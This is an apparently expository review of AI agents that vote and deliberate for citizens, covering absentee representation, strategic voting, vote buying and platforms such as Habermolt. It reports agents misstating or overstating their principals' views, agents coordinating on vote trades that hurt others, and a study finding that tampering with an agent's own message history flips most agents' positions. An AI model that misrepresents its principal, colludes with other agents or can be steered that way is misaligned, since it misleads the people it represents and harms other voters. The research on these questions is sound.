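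A city can also give more weight to votes from groups with low turnout. Faliszewski and colleagues suggest that under the method of equal shares, voters from low-turnout districts could start with a larger share of the budget. They also present the counterargument that giving every voter the same share follows the principle of one person, one vote and encourages districts to raise turnout.

Weighting and imputation can give the same total. Suppose 20 of 100 renters vote, 15 of them for the library. Counting each vote five times gives the library 75 votes. Filling in the other 80 ballots with the same 75% support adds 60 votes to the original 15, which also makes 75. An agent whose only information about its principal is that they rent can't be expected to improve on either method, and its model may add bias. Agents are worth using only if they have information that distinguishes their principals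 from similar people who voted.

*Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (2019) describes a more cautious method, which picks the option that would do best if all the missing votes went against it. In the library vote at the start of this section, the library would get at least 12 votes for it and at least 16 against. It would lose again, because this method makes no guess about what absent people want.

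### People who could not vote and people who chose not to

Each method makes an assumption about the people who are missing:

| Method | Assumption about absent people |
|---|---|
| Counting only the votes cast | They would have voted like those who took part, or they accept the result |
| Recording an empty ballot | They approve of none of the options |
| Weighting the votes cast | They would have voted like voters from the same district or group |
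| Matching or multiple imputation | They would have voted like voters with similar recorded characteristics |
| An agent based on a profile | Their profile is enough for a model to infer their choices |
| A delegate based on past ballots | They still want what they wanted when they last voted |

Of these methods, only counting the votes cast allows for people who deliberately leave the decision to others. Shah and colleagues have in mind voters kept away by illness, emergencies or other barriers, and they reject the idea that absence means consent. Majumdar and colleagues limit their proposal to people who want to take part but face obstacles, and say agents should not replace those who abstain on purpose. But they count low trust as an obstacle, and someone who distrusts the city government may be staying away in protest. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025),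 a later summary of the same research, acknowledges that abstaining can send a powerful message.

A demographic profile or a record of past votes doesn't show why somebody is not voting this time. The simplest solution is to ask people in advance whether an agent should vote for them when they can't, and on which subjects. This would also protect the right to abstain. But people with little interest or trust in politics, whom the agents in Aarau were meant to represent, may be the least likely to answer.

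A wrong guess about why people are absent also affects those who vote. In the reading room example, the seven residents who voted had about 1,430 euros each to spend before agents joined and 1,000 afterwards. If the other three had been content to let their neighbours decide, their agents would have taken control of 3,000 euros that nobody had asked them to spend.

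## Strategic behaviour by voters and by their agents

In the examples so far, people tell their agents what they want and the agents vote accordingly. But people may say too little or lie, and an agent may misstate its principal's preferences on the ballot to get that person a better result.

### How much to tell an agent

Informing an agent takes effort, and some of the benefit goes to other people who want the same thing. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, treat the choice of how much to reveal as a game between two people. Each person's preference is a point θ on a scale, and both agents start from the model prior, μ. If a person reveals a share α of the relevant information, the agent's estimate is on average

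Estimate = λ(α) × θ + (1 − λ(α)) × μ

where λ(α) is the weight the agent gives to what its principal has revealed. It is 0 for someone who reveals nothing and 1 for someone who reveals everything. The decision is the average of the two estimates, and each person tries to minimise a loss:

Loss = (θ − decision)² + c(α)

The cost of revealing information, c, rises ever more steeply. Revealing everything would cost an infinite amount, so nobody does.

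Suppose two committee members must decide how many hours a week a library should open in the evening, and the model prior is 5. The table shows the equilibrium, in which neither member could reduce their own loss by revealing more or less. It uses the formulas from Chen and colleagues' numerical examples, λ(α) = α and c(α) = −ln(1 − α).

| | Both want 8 hours | One wants 8, the other 2 | One wants 8, the other 6 |
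|---|---|---|---|
| Share each reveals | 67%, 67% | 89%, 89% | 81%, 0% |
| Agents' estimates | 7, 7 | 7.7, 2.3 | 7.4, 5 |
| Decision with agents | 7 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Decision in person | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Agents are better for the pair if attending costs each person more than | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Someone who wants 8 hours should keep revealing information until the gain from a better decision no longer exceeds the extra cost. That happens when

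3 × (8 − decision) = 1 / (1 − α)

where 3 is the distance between 8 hours and the prior. If both people want 8 hours and reveal α, the decision is 5 + 3α. This gives 9(1 − α)² = 1, so α is 2/3. If the other person wants 2 hours, the two agents pull in opposite directions and the decision stays at 5. Each person is then three hours from their goal instead of one, which makes extra information three times as valuable, and each reveals 8/9.

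People who agree therefore free-ride on each other. The two who want 8 hours would both be better off if they could commit to revealing about 76% each, but each is tempted to reveal less and rely on the other. People who disagree reveal too much because they want to stop the other side from winning, even though they would get the same five hours if neither told their agent anything.

In the last column, the person who wants 6 hours says nothing and gets 6.2, which is closer to their wish than the 7 hours they would get in person. The outcome is worse for the other person, because their view is further from the model's prior. People who happen to agree with the prior are thus represented even if they say nothing.

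Agents never improve the decision for the pair as a whole in this model, since averaging people's true preferences already gives the smallest total of squared distances. They can only save effort, and the last row of the table gives the point at which this saving outweighs both the worse decision and the burden of informing the agents. Agents that are easier to inform do better. If revealing information were a quarter as burdensome, the two people who want 8 hours would each reveal 5/6 and get 7.5 hours.

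Chen and colleagues study only two people, but the same calculation gives worse results for larger groups. In a committee of ten who all want 8 hours, each member has a tenth of the influence and reveals only about a quarter of the information, so the library opens for 5.8 hours. With 18 or more members, nobody reveals anything, and a unanimous committee gets the model's 5 hours. Downs's paradox of voting applies here too, because an agent removes the effort of casting a ballot, but a person with little influence over the result still has little reason to inform the agent. Real people may be more conscientious than the calculation assumes, just as many vote despite the paradox.

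### Lying to one's own agent

In this game people can hold information back but can't lie. If they could lie, the committee member who wants 8 hours might claim to want 12 to raise the average.

No agent, however capable, can remove such temptations entirely. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a theorem about "game forms", procedures in which people choose moves and the moves determine an outcome. Unless one person dictates the result or only two outcomes are possible, no game form without an element of chance can guarantee everyone a move that is best whatever the others do. The theorem also applies to a vote by agents, where the moves are the instructions people give, and the agents' reasoning and the voting rule together turn those instructions into an outcome. Language models add some chance, but this helps little, because the only lotteries that never reward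 strategy choose at random among procedures in which one voter decides or only two options can win.

The revelation principle, a standard result in the design of collective procedures, offers weaker protection. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, explain it by imagining an "interface layer" between people and an election. People tell the layer their preferences, and it submits the ballots they would have cast if voting strategically. Since the layer already does whatever is best for each person, nobody gains by misleading it. Honesty is best only if the others are honest too and the layer predicts their ballots correctly, so there is no conflict with Gibbard's theorem. The outcome is also the same as strategic voting would have produced without the layer, even if that outcome is bad.

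Lorrie Cranor developed a practical version called declared-strategy voting in the 1990s. The website *Declared-Strategy Voting* illustrates it with supporters of Ross Perot, an independent candidate in the 1992 American presidential election. They had to choose between an honest vote that would be wasted and a useful vote for their second choice. With declared-strategy voting, they would instead rate each candidate honestly, and the system would work out the most effective ballot. One method in Cranor (1996) predicts the result from honest ballots, adjusts every ballot to that prediction, and repeats until the result stops changing.

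If a system votes strategically for everyone, then for one kind of decision, voters can do no better than tell it what they really want, whatever the others say. In *Nonmanipulable collective decision-making for games*, LeGrand, Roden and Cytron consider a group that chooses a percentage by averaging its members' ballots. Suppose three residents want to spend 25%, 40% and 70% of a budget on parks. Honest ballots average 45%, but the third resident could raise that to 55% by claiming to want 100%. If the system votes strategically for all three, the ballots settle at 0%, 20% and 100%, and the outcome is 40%. The first resident would prefer less, but exaggerating wouldn't help because the system has already cast the lowest possible ballot for her. The third would prefer more, but already has the highest possible ballot. The second has exactly what he wants.

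The proof assumes that everyone prefers outcomes closer to their ideal. That assumption fails for someone who wants to spend either 70% on a bridge or nothing, because half a bridge is useless. Gibbard's theorem allows people to have any preferences, so the proof doesn't contradict it.

With ordinary options, voters can gain by lying to their own agents. Of the nine residents in the earlier example, four favour the park, three the pool and two the library, and the last two groups both rank the park last. Under plurality, the park wins unless the agents of those five residents unite behind the pool or the library. If the pool supporters tell their agents that they dislike the library as much as the park, those agents have no reason to compromise. The library supporters' agents then do best to vote for the pool, which wins by five votes to four. But if the library supporters also lie, saying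 that they dislike the pool as much as the park, neither group's agents compromise and the park wins. The best thing to tell an agent therefore depends on what other people tell theirs, as Gibbard's theorem implies it sometimes must.

In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) found similar incentives in repeated games between agents that learn from experience. In one example, two firms let agents decide how much to produce. If both owners report their true costs of 1/2 per unit, each earns 1/36. If only one owner lies, claiming a cost of 3/8, she earns 1/32 because her agent produces more and the rival's agent learns to produce less. If both owners choose their best lie, each earns only 1/50. Lying can help an owner because her agent finds the best response to what others do but ignores how they will respond to it. Agents that adjust their ballots to one another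 over many rounds could create the same incentive, although none of the games in the paper is a vote.

### When both sides vote strategically

Software could make strategic voting much more common. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that an expert needs to write the code for voting strategically only once, and anyone can then copy it to large numbers of agents, including those of people who know nothing about strategy. If every agent uses such code, the result can be worse than if none did.

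Suppose five people choose among options A, B and C by the Borda count, which gives 2, 1 and 0 points to each voter's first, second and third choices. Three of them rank the options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Ballots of the three | Ballots of the two | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | B, C, A (honest) | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| A, C, B | B, C, A (honest) | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
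| A, C, B | C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

With honest ballots, B beats A by 7 points to 6. The three voters who prefer A can make A win by ranking B last. The other two like A least, so they respond by ranking C first, and C wins, even though it had the lowest honest score and all five voters prefer B to it.

Theorists call a strategic vote safe if it can't leave the voter worse off, however many like-minded people vote the same way. The three voters' ballots are safe in this sense as long as the other two vote honestly, but the plan backfires because those two react. An agent that votes strategically therefore has to consider its opponents as well as its allies.

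In *AI's War on Manipulation*, Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010) describe an imaginary country of 209 voters. Nearly all of them favour one of two options, but each camp ranks the other's favourite last, so a third option wins even though it is the first choice of only seven voters. Faliszewski and Procaccia add that software agents have no moral obligation to vote honestly.

### Does difficulty deter manipulation?

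A useful false ballot is easy to find under many common rules, as Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) first showed in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, although some researchers hoped for a time that finding one would be too hard. A voter who knows the other ballots puts her preferred winner first, then fills each lower place with any option that would not overtake it there. Suppose one of the three A supporters in the example knows that the other four ballots are honest. They give A 4 points, B 6 and C 2. Putting A first brings A to 6. B would overtake A from second place but C would not, so she ranks C second and B last, and A ties for the win.

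This procedure fails under a version of Copeland's method, which counts pairwise wins. This version breaks ties much as some chess tournaments do, by choosing the option whose defeated rivals have the highest total score. Moving a favourite up can therefore also help its competitors. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful false ballot under this rule is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

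But an NP-complete problem can still be easy in most cases that arise in practice. With six options there are only 720 possible rankings, so a voter who knows the other ballots can try them all. Later work examined how often manipulation succeeds when every ranking is equally likely. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) covers elections with at least four options and rules that treat all options alike. It proves that unless such a rule is close to a dictatorship, the share of situations in which someone can gain from a false ballot can't shrink very quickly as voters and options are added, and it concludes that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that with three options, even a randomly chosen false ballot has a non-negligible chance of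 success. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) extends the result to rules that favour some options over others.

These proofs don't show that manipulation is common. For ten voters and four options, Isaksson and colleagues guarantee only a minimum probability of manipulation below one in 10²⁵. Real votes also follow patterns, unlike the random votes the proofs assume. In 2010, Faliszewski and Procaccia still considered it an open question whether manipulation is common.

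In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how hard it is to vote strategically by training more than 100,000 small neural networks to do so under eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network controlled one ballot and had its own voter's preferences, but only partial information about the other voters, such as how many first places each candidate would get or which candidate would win each pairwise contest. They measured how much a network's ballot improved the result for its voter compared with an honest ballot.

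- **Borda count and plurality:** Networks learned to exploit both rules knowing only the winners of the pairwise contests. The Borda count was especially vulnerable.
- **Instant runoff:** This rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. A voter with full information could often exploit it, but networks with partial information gained little.
- **Minimax and Split Cycle:** These two pairwise rules were the hardest to exploit overall. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest majority in every cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated.

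The results also depended on how the researchers generated voters' preferences. When voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred closer candidates, even the best networks could not benefit from manipulating under Minimax or Split Cycle. With less structured preferences, large enough networks gained something under all eight rules, including Nanson's method, which is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow.

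These networks were much simpler than today's language models. Each also faced honest opponents, so the experiment shows which rules a lone strategist can easily exploit, but not what happens when every voter has a strategic agent. The results also complicate the choice of a voting rule. The Borda count is much easier to manipulate than pairwise rules, but Kahng and colleagues showed that it withstands agents' prediction errors better. It therefore suits a town whose agents are inaccurate but vote sincerely, while a pairwise rule is safer if the agents are accurate and strategic. In the example with five voters, Minimax, a pairwise rule, would elect A however the other two voted, because three of the five rank it first.

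A town could also limit what agents know. With six candidates, knowing how many first-place votes each would get was useful for exploiting only plurality and possibly the Borda count. Publishing only first-choice totals before a vote would therefore give strategic agents less useful information than publishing pairwise results. But this protection would disappear if the agents could ask one another how they planned to vote.

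### Voting in rounds

Iterative voting, in which voters take turns changing their ballots after seeing a provisional result, makes strategy part of the procedure. Agents could complete the rounds in seconds, and the process can improve the result. Suppose the nine residents vote by plurality and the park leads after the first round. If the two library supporters then switch to the pool, the pool wins by five votes to four and no one has a reason to move again. If the three pool supporters move first and all switch to the library, the library wins and that result is also stable. Whoever sets the order of moves may therefore determine which project wins.

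The process may also never end. In the Borda example, C wins after both groups have voted strategically. The group of three can then return to its honest ballots and elect A with 6 points, against 5 for B and 4 for C. The group of two responds by returning to its own honest ballots, and B wins again. If each group always votes together, as it might when all its agents run the same software, at least one group always has a reason to change its ballots. The winner then depends on when the voting stops. Organisers could fix the order and number of rounds in advance, but agents that know which round is the last will wait until then to make their decisive change. A random stopping time would make this harder but would leave the choice of winner partly to luck.

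### Buying votes

A vote buyer needs evidence that the seller voted as agreed. A polling booth makes such evidence hard to get, and many countries require secret ballots by law. A voting agent's instructions, its record of past votes and its answers about how it would vote can all serve as evidence. A single payment for a standing instruction could also buy a person's vote on every question for years.

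Detailed preferences also help a briber find the votes that are cheapest to change. Faliszewski and Procaccia describe a form of bribery in which the price depends on which options a voter has to swap. A voter might swap her two least favourite options for a small payment but refuse to move her first choice at any price. In the Borda example, a briber who wants A to win could pay the two B supporters to rank B, A, C instead of B, C, A. They would still put their favourite first, but A would win by 8 points to 7.

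Grandi suggests looking for remedies in cryptography and mentions decoy ballots, which look real to a buyer but don't count. If half the ballots on offer were decoys, each real vote would cost the buyer twice as much on average. The equivalent for agents would be decoy instructions. A system could also let people privately change an instruction at any time before the count, so that what they show a buyer proves nothing. Internet elections in Estonia already let people replace an earlier vote.

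These protections conflict with Grandi's demand that an avatar explain its behaviour to its principal. To correct a mistake, people need to know how their agent voted, but any record that proves this to them would also prove it to a vote buyer who saw it. As a compromise, the agent could explain how it intends to vote but keep the final ballot secret, even from its principal. The principal could then correct the agent's reasoning but could not check whether it had voted as promised.

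### Agents that coordinate

One false ballot rarely matters in a large election, but agents can act together. Faliszewski and Procaccia report a threshold for rules such as plurality and the Borda count. Under fairly general assumptions about how people vote, a coalition can almost always change the winner if it is much larger than the square root of the number of other voters, and almost never if it is much smaller. For a million other voters, the square root is 1,000, so several thousand coordinated agents might swing a close vote in a large city, but not one where one option has a big lead.

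If such agents run on the same model and have similar instructions, they may all settle on the same false ballot without communicating, as the three A supporters' agents did. They could also influence the result before the vote by dominating a discussion or refusing to compromise.

When a question has only two options, voters have no reason to cast a false ballot on that question alone, because voting for the option they prefer can never help the other. But their agents can still trade votes across questions. Suppose a library would benefit Ana by 3 and harm Ben and Carla by 2 each, while a pool would benefit Ben by 3 and harm Ana and Carla by 2 each. Without a trade, each proposal would lose by two votes to one. If Ana's and Ben's agents agree to support both, both pass. Ana and Ben each gain 1, but Carla loses 4, so the group loses 2 overall.

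People make such deals too, and some are beneficial because they let a minority win on the question it cares about most. But agents could search thousands of questions for trades that benefit both sides, with almost no effort. Sealed ballots would make the deals harder to enforce, because neither agent could check that the other had kept its promise. A town could also require agents to disclose their agreements before the vote, which would at least give Carla's agent a chance to make Ana or Ben a better offer.

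## Agents that deliberate on people's behalf

Ana's and Ben's agents only traded votes. Agents can also exchange reasons and look for a proposal that more people would accept, which is closer to what political theorists mean by deliberation. An agent's mistakes can then spread, because what it writes may change what the others write.

### A mediator for people who are present

In Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, one language model drafts many possible group statements from the written opinions of up to five people, and a second predicts how each person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the drafts to show the group. The participants rank these drafts, write critiques of the winner and then rank a revised set. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

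In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the machine with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators by a modest margin. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the machine's statements at just over 56%. Participants often changed their views, and groups ended up less divided.

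The machine already simulates voters in a simple way, by predicting how participants would rank the drafts and using those rankings to choose which drafts they see. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. A wrong prediction does limited harm because participants still rank the drafts themselves and can object to the winner. They would lose this safeguard if agents also did the ranking and objecting.

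### How Habermolt works

On Low and Duys's platform, Habermolt, agents write the opinions, propose the statements and rank them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) reports 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

The agent first interviews its principal in a chat. It then adds what it judges worth keeping to its memory, a plain text document that it uses in every later deliberation.

After that, the agent can work alone. It looks through the open deliberations on a schedule the principal sets and joins those where it judges that its memory is sufficient. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences. It is instructed not to hedge, but to say so if its memory gives no clear signal. The principal can also send the agent into a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about the topic.

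Next, the agents look for a common position. Each agent can read all the opinions and propose a group statement if it judges that an important position is missing. Every agent ranks all the statements, and the Schulze method determines the winner.

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time, and a statement that beats all the others wins. It settles cycles by also counting indirect wins, which are chains of direct wins. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose four agents rank three statements A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by six votes to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four. A also beats C indirectly, through B, and the weaker link in that chain has six votes. C's direct win over A has only five, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct win has six votes, while B's chain back to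 A includes C's five-vote win. A therefore wins.

The principal can edit the memory, an opinion, a ranking or a statement at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result. There are no rounds, so new statements can arrive after agents have ranked the old ones. The platform places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents review it. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but it can favour the new statement. If three statements each have a third of the first places, a fourth that enters every ranking in second place beats each of them by two to one, so it would win before the other agents had considered it.

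### Opinions that sound alike

If agents express their principals' own views, their opinions on a contested question should vary. Low and colleagues checked this with cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and is close to 1 when their content is nearly the same. Opinions that agents wrote on their own initiative had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own initiative began with "Technical safety governance is".

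The lower figure comes from only 33 opinions, compared with 766 autonomous ones. People who complete an interview on a topic may also already have more distinctive views about it, so the interview may not account for the whole difference.

Still, the model prior probably filled gaps in what the agents knew. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar to one another (0.747). Longer memories didn't help either. The more text an agent had about its principal, the more its opinion resembled the others, though the correlation was weak (0.15). Hundreds of survey answers also added little to the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested. A long record of someone's views on housing may not help an agent predict her views on AI regulation.

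### Representative or specific

Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten deliberations. The baseline was a single request to a language model to read all the opinions and write a statement. Two other models judged, for each agent, whether a statement represented the agent's principal better than the baseline did. They also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for text that reads like legislation.

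| Method | Better than baseline, GPT-5.4 mini as judge | Better than baseline, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Actionability, GPT-5.4 mini | Actionability, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single request for a specific statement | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Habermolt | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Habermolt's statements were the most representative of the ten, but they were vague. Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness trades off against specificity, because a statement that says who must do what by when gives people more to reject.

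The judges disagreed about how large the trade-off is. According to GPT-5.4 mini, the specific statement represented only about a quarter of the principals better than the baseline did. According to Claude Haiku 4.5, it did so for 87%, nearly as many as Habermolt's own statement did. If Haiku is right, a town would give up little by asking for specifics. The researchers did not ask the principals themselves, which could have settled the matter.

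### Few people correct their agents

Eight of the 91 people who submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on Habermolt ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted or may never have looked at it.

The few recorded complaints suggest what the others might have found. Some agents overstated their principals' views, for example by calling AI "essential" infrastructure where the person preferred "supporting". Other agents left out part of a position. One user could not understand the opinion written in their name and asked for simpler language. Another objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but kept the conclusion the user was disputing, and the user gave up.

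A successful correction usually updates the agent's memory and so affects its later opinions, but the same mistake stays in earlier deliberations until the principal finds and changes each one. Principals therefore have more to check when their agents do more for them.

### Which agents get their way

Habermolt's agents read one another's opinions but do not argue back and forth. In Anthis and colleagues' system, the agents take turns speaking while a separate agent revises the group's draft.

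At first the agents agreed too easily. In 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents, every group finished in the earliest possible round, and 916 of the resulting policies required human approval for some kinds of action. The researchers then had the agents divide budgets, since more money for one priority means less for another. On AI and privacy, for example, five agents had to split the money among consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, data minimisation and personal ownership of data.

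Anthis and colleagues used invented personas as principals and measured each one's influence by the overlap between the budget that persona wanted and the group's final budget. If a persona wants 40% for one priority and 20% for each of the other three, and the group gives 25% to each of the four, the overlap is 85%.

The main experiment covered 5,947 discussions with randomly varied instructions. Principals had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to demand specific percentages. Honest percentages worked better than exaggerated ones. Speaking later in a round also helped. Telling agents to argue from logic rather than from personal stories made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, with GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in between.

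A second experiment, with 6,000 discussions among agents running on five Gemini models, gives the size of these effects:

| Change | Gain in overlap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-step scale | 0.34 |
| Stating honest percentages | 2.45 |
| Stating exaggerated percentages | 2.12 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.75 |
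| Using the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.28 |

The gains from longer messages and the benefit of having an agent at all both look small. On average, a group's final budget overlapped by 75% with what each of its principals wanted, compared with 69% for budgets from groups in which the principal had no agent. If the effect of length is steady, going from 5 to 100 words per message adds about 3.4 points, more than half of that six-point difference.

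How long an agent speaks and how stubborn it is have nothing to do with how good its principal's case is. Once people learned that long speeches and stubbornness sway discussions, everyone would have a reason to demand both from their agents, and anyone wanting to manipulate a discussion would try them first. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a speaking budget. A town could also run all the agents on one model to remove the differences between models, but their errors might then become more alike.

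### How people felt about being represented

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans for a preregistered study, meaning that they had published their hypotheses in advance. Each participant went through three processes in random order, and each process produced a budget:

- **Direct discussion:** the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played invented characters.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the discussion.
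- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself, using that interview and four invented ones.

Participants rated direct discussion 7.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, being represented by an agent 6.9, and the single AI 6.1. By these ratings, agents recovered only about half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion (0.8 of 1.5 points). Anthis and colleagues calculate that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction, which matches the results of a separate satisfaction questionnaire, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

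Participants did not talk to other people in any of the three processes. In the direct discussion, each participant was the only human among four AI agents, and one described having trouble keeping up with "the AI bots". The study therefore can't show how representation by an agent compares with an ordinary meeting. Participants' opinions split evenly when they were asked to compare representation by an agent with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried.

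Most participants agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. But these judgements explained almost none of the preference for speaking in person, so being represented by an agent lacked something else. Some participants wrote that they had no control over the discussion, and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Compared with direct discussion, participants liked being represented more when their agents were less cooperative. People may therefore ask for uncooperative agents, even though this behaviour gives an agent undue influence over everyone else.

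### Drift towards the model prior

An agent can also misrepresent its principal by changing its position during the discussion. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and two smaller models play Republicans and Democrats who debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent was told only that it was an American, so its answers revealed the model's default views. As the debates went on, the partisans' ratings of each problem's seriousness moved towards the third agent's, whether or not that agent took part. Even Republicans debating each other became more moderate, whereas like-minded humans tend to make one another more extreme.

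The researchers then retrained one of the smaller models on 2,000 answers with a particular political slant. Its agents had the same life stories as before, but they now drifted towards the new slant. The views they ended up with therefore depended on the model and not just on the arguments.

Later studies found the same pattern with other models and set-ups. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of agents converged, usually after a single round, on a point that varied by topic and was often close to the model's unprompted opinion. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that Republican agents moved towards Democratic positions while Democratic agents mostly kept their positions. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), even groups that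 started with a large majority in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while groups that started against it tended to stay against it. The bias on veganism was in favour.

Testing each agent for bias before a discussion would not catch every bias that emerges in the group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) had 24 agents play a game in random pairs, in which both agents gained points if they named the same letter and lost points otherwise. The whole population soon settled on one letter, and some letters won more often than others, even where individual agents had shown no initial preference. The bias came from how agents reacted to earlier successes and failures. A platform that looks for the most widely acceptable statement also rewards agreement, though a political debate is very different from a naming game.

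Some of the drift occurs without discussion. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, compared groups of 25 agents with the same agents working alone, each seeing only its own earlier text. After ten rounds on a contested topic, the solitary agents had lost an average of 44% of the variance in their opinions. The groups ended up with less variety than the solitary agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. In 53 runs, every agent that still took a side took the same one. Three sets of instructions designed to preserve variety mostly delayed the loss by about one round. All the agents ran on small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

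Jang and colleagues found that larger models have a similar problem. On six of seven policy questions, groups of GPT-6 agents finished with roughly the same split whether they had started evenly divided or all on one side. Agents also gave little weight to one another's arguments, changing sides less often when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when it had no source. When the same argument appeared as the agent's own previous message, 81% to 93% of agents changed sides, so someone who could tamper with that record could switch most agents' positions with little need to persuade them.

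A transcript may not reveal how agents' deliberation differs from people's. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 five-agent discussions on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected citizens discuss a public issue and make recommendations. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as people's, but the agents started with about a third of the diversity. Their answers then moved further apart, whereas people's usually move closer together.

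The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Fadel and colleagues. Fadel and colleagues assigned their agents positions across a whole scale, which left plenty of room to converge. Flechtner's agents started close together, and Flechtner measured diversity across their answers to dozens of questions.

Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which tests whether people who agree about the relevant considerations also agree about policy to the same degree. For each pair of participants, it takes the correlation between their views on the considerations and the correlation between their policy rankings:

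Index = 1 − 2 × (average difference between the two correlations)

If two people's views on the considerations correlate at 0.8 but their policy rankings correlate at only 0.2, the correlations differ by 0.6 and the pair scores −0.2. If both correlations were −0.5, the pair would score a perfect 1, because their disagreement about policy would reflect their disagreement about the considerations. The index reliably rises during successful human assemblies. Among agents, the gains were small and mostly limited to practical questions rather than ethical ones.

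Agents that are free to change position tend to drift toward the underlying model's default positions. Designers can reduce this drift by reminding agents of their principals' positions, as Jang and colleagues did, but agents that never change position can only repeat their principals' views to one another. Jang and colleagues see more promise in using such discussions to bring out arguments for people to read.

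### If discussion is meant to change people's minds

Many theorists value deliberation because people may change their minds while deliberating. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists this among the qualities that distinguish deliberation from adding up preferences. When an agent deliberates in a person's place, that person doesn't hear the arguments and has no occasion to reconsider.

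The group's decision may suffer too. Suppose the nine residents held a meeting, and two of the four park supporters switched to the library after hearing from a neighbour whose flat is too noisy to read in. Under plurality, the library would win with four votes, against three for the pool and two for the park. Agents that kept to everyone's original views would elect the park, and so fail the test of outcome equivalence even though each had copied its principal's stated view perfectly. Such reversals may be uncommon, since three days of deliberation hardly changed the overall result of the Korean reactor poll.

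People may also lose the ability to deliberate. A speech in the online archive SayIt compares delegated deliberation to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us. The speaker had the Habermas Machine in mind, but its users write and judge for themselves, so the comparison fits Habermolt better. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* proposes judging deliberation tools by whether participants are more capable at the end than at the start. Gudiño-Rosero has a similar concern about "political deskilling" and, in a thesis, proposes building digital twins of political parties from records of their past decisions and statements, to inform human decisions instead of replacing them.

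Low and Duys accept that much of the value of deliberation lies in the process, but reply that agents are for discussions that people could not have joined anyway. A tenant who can't attend a committee meeting loses no practice at deliberating by sending an agent. This is a good answer as long as agents only stand in for people who would have been absent, but some tenants who would have come may stay at home once they have an agent to send.

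Another reply is that people can learn from a discussion that their agents had for them. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants' own preferred budgets changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 when they spoke themselves. The difference is small, but the study had no comparison group that simply answered twice, so some of the change in both cases may be ordinary variation in people's answers. Participants also rated the discussion as it happened, so they must have paid it some attention, whereas most Habermolt users are absent when their agents deliberate. Low and colleagues can't tell whether users who revise an opinion have changed their minds or are correcting a mistake, and suggest asking them.

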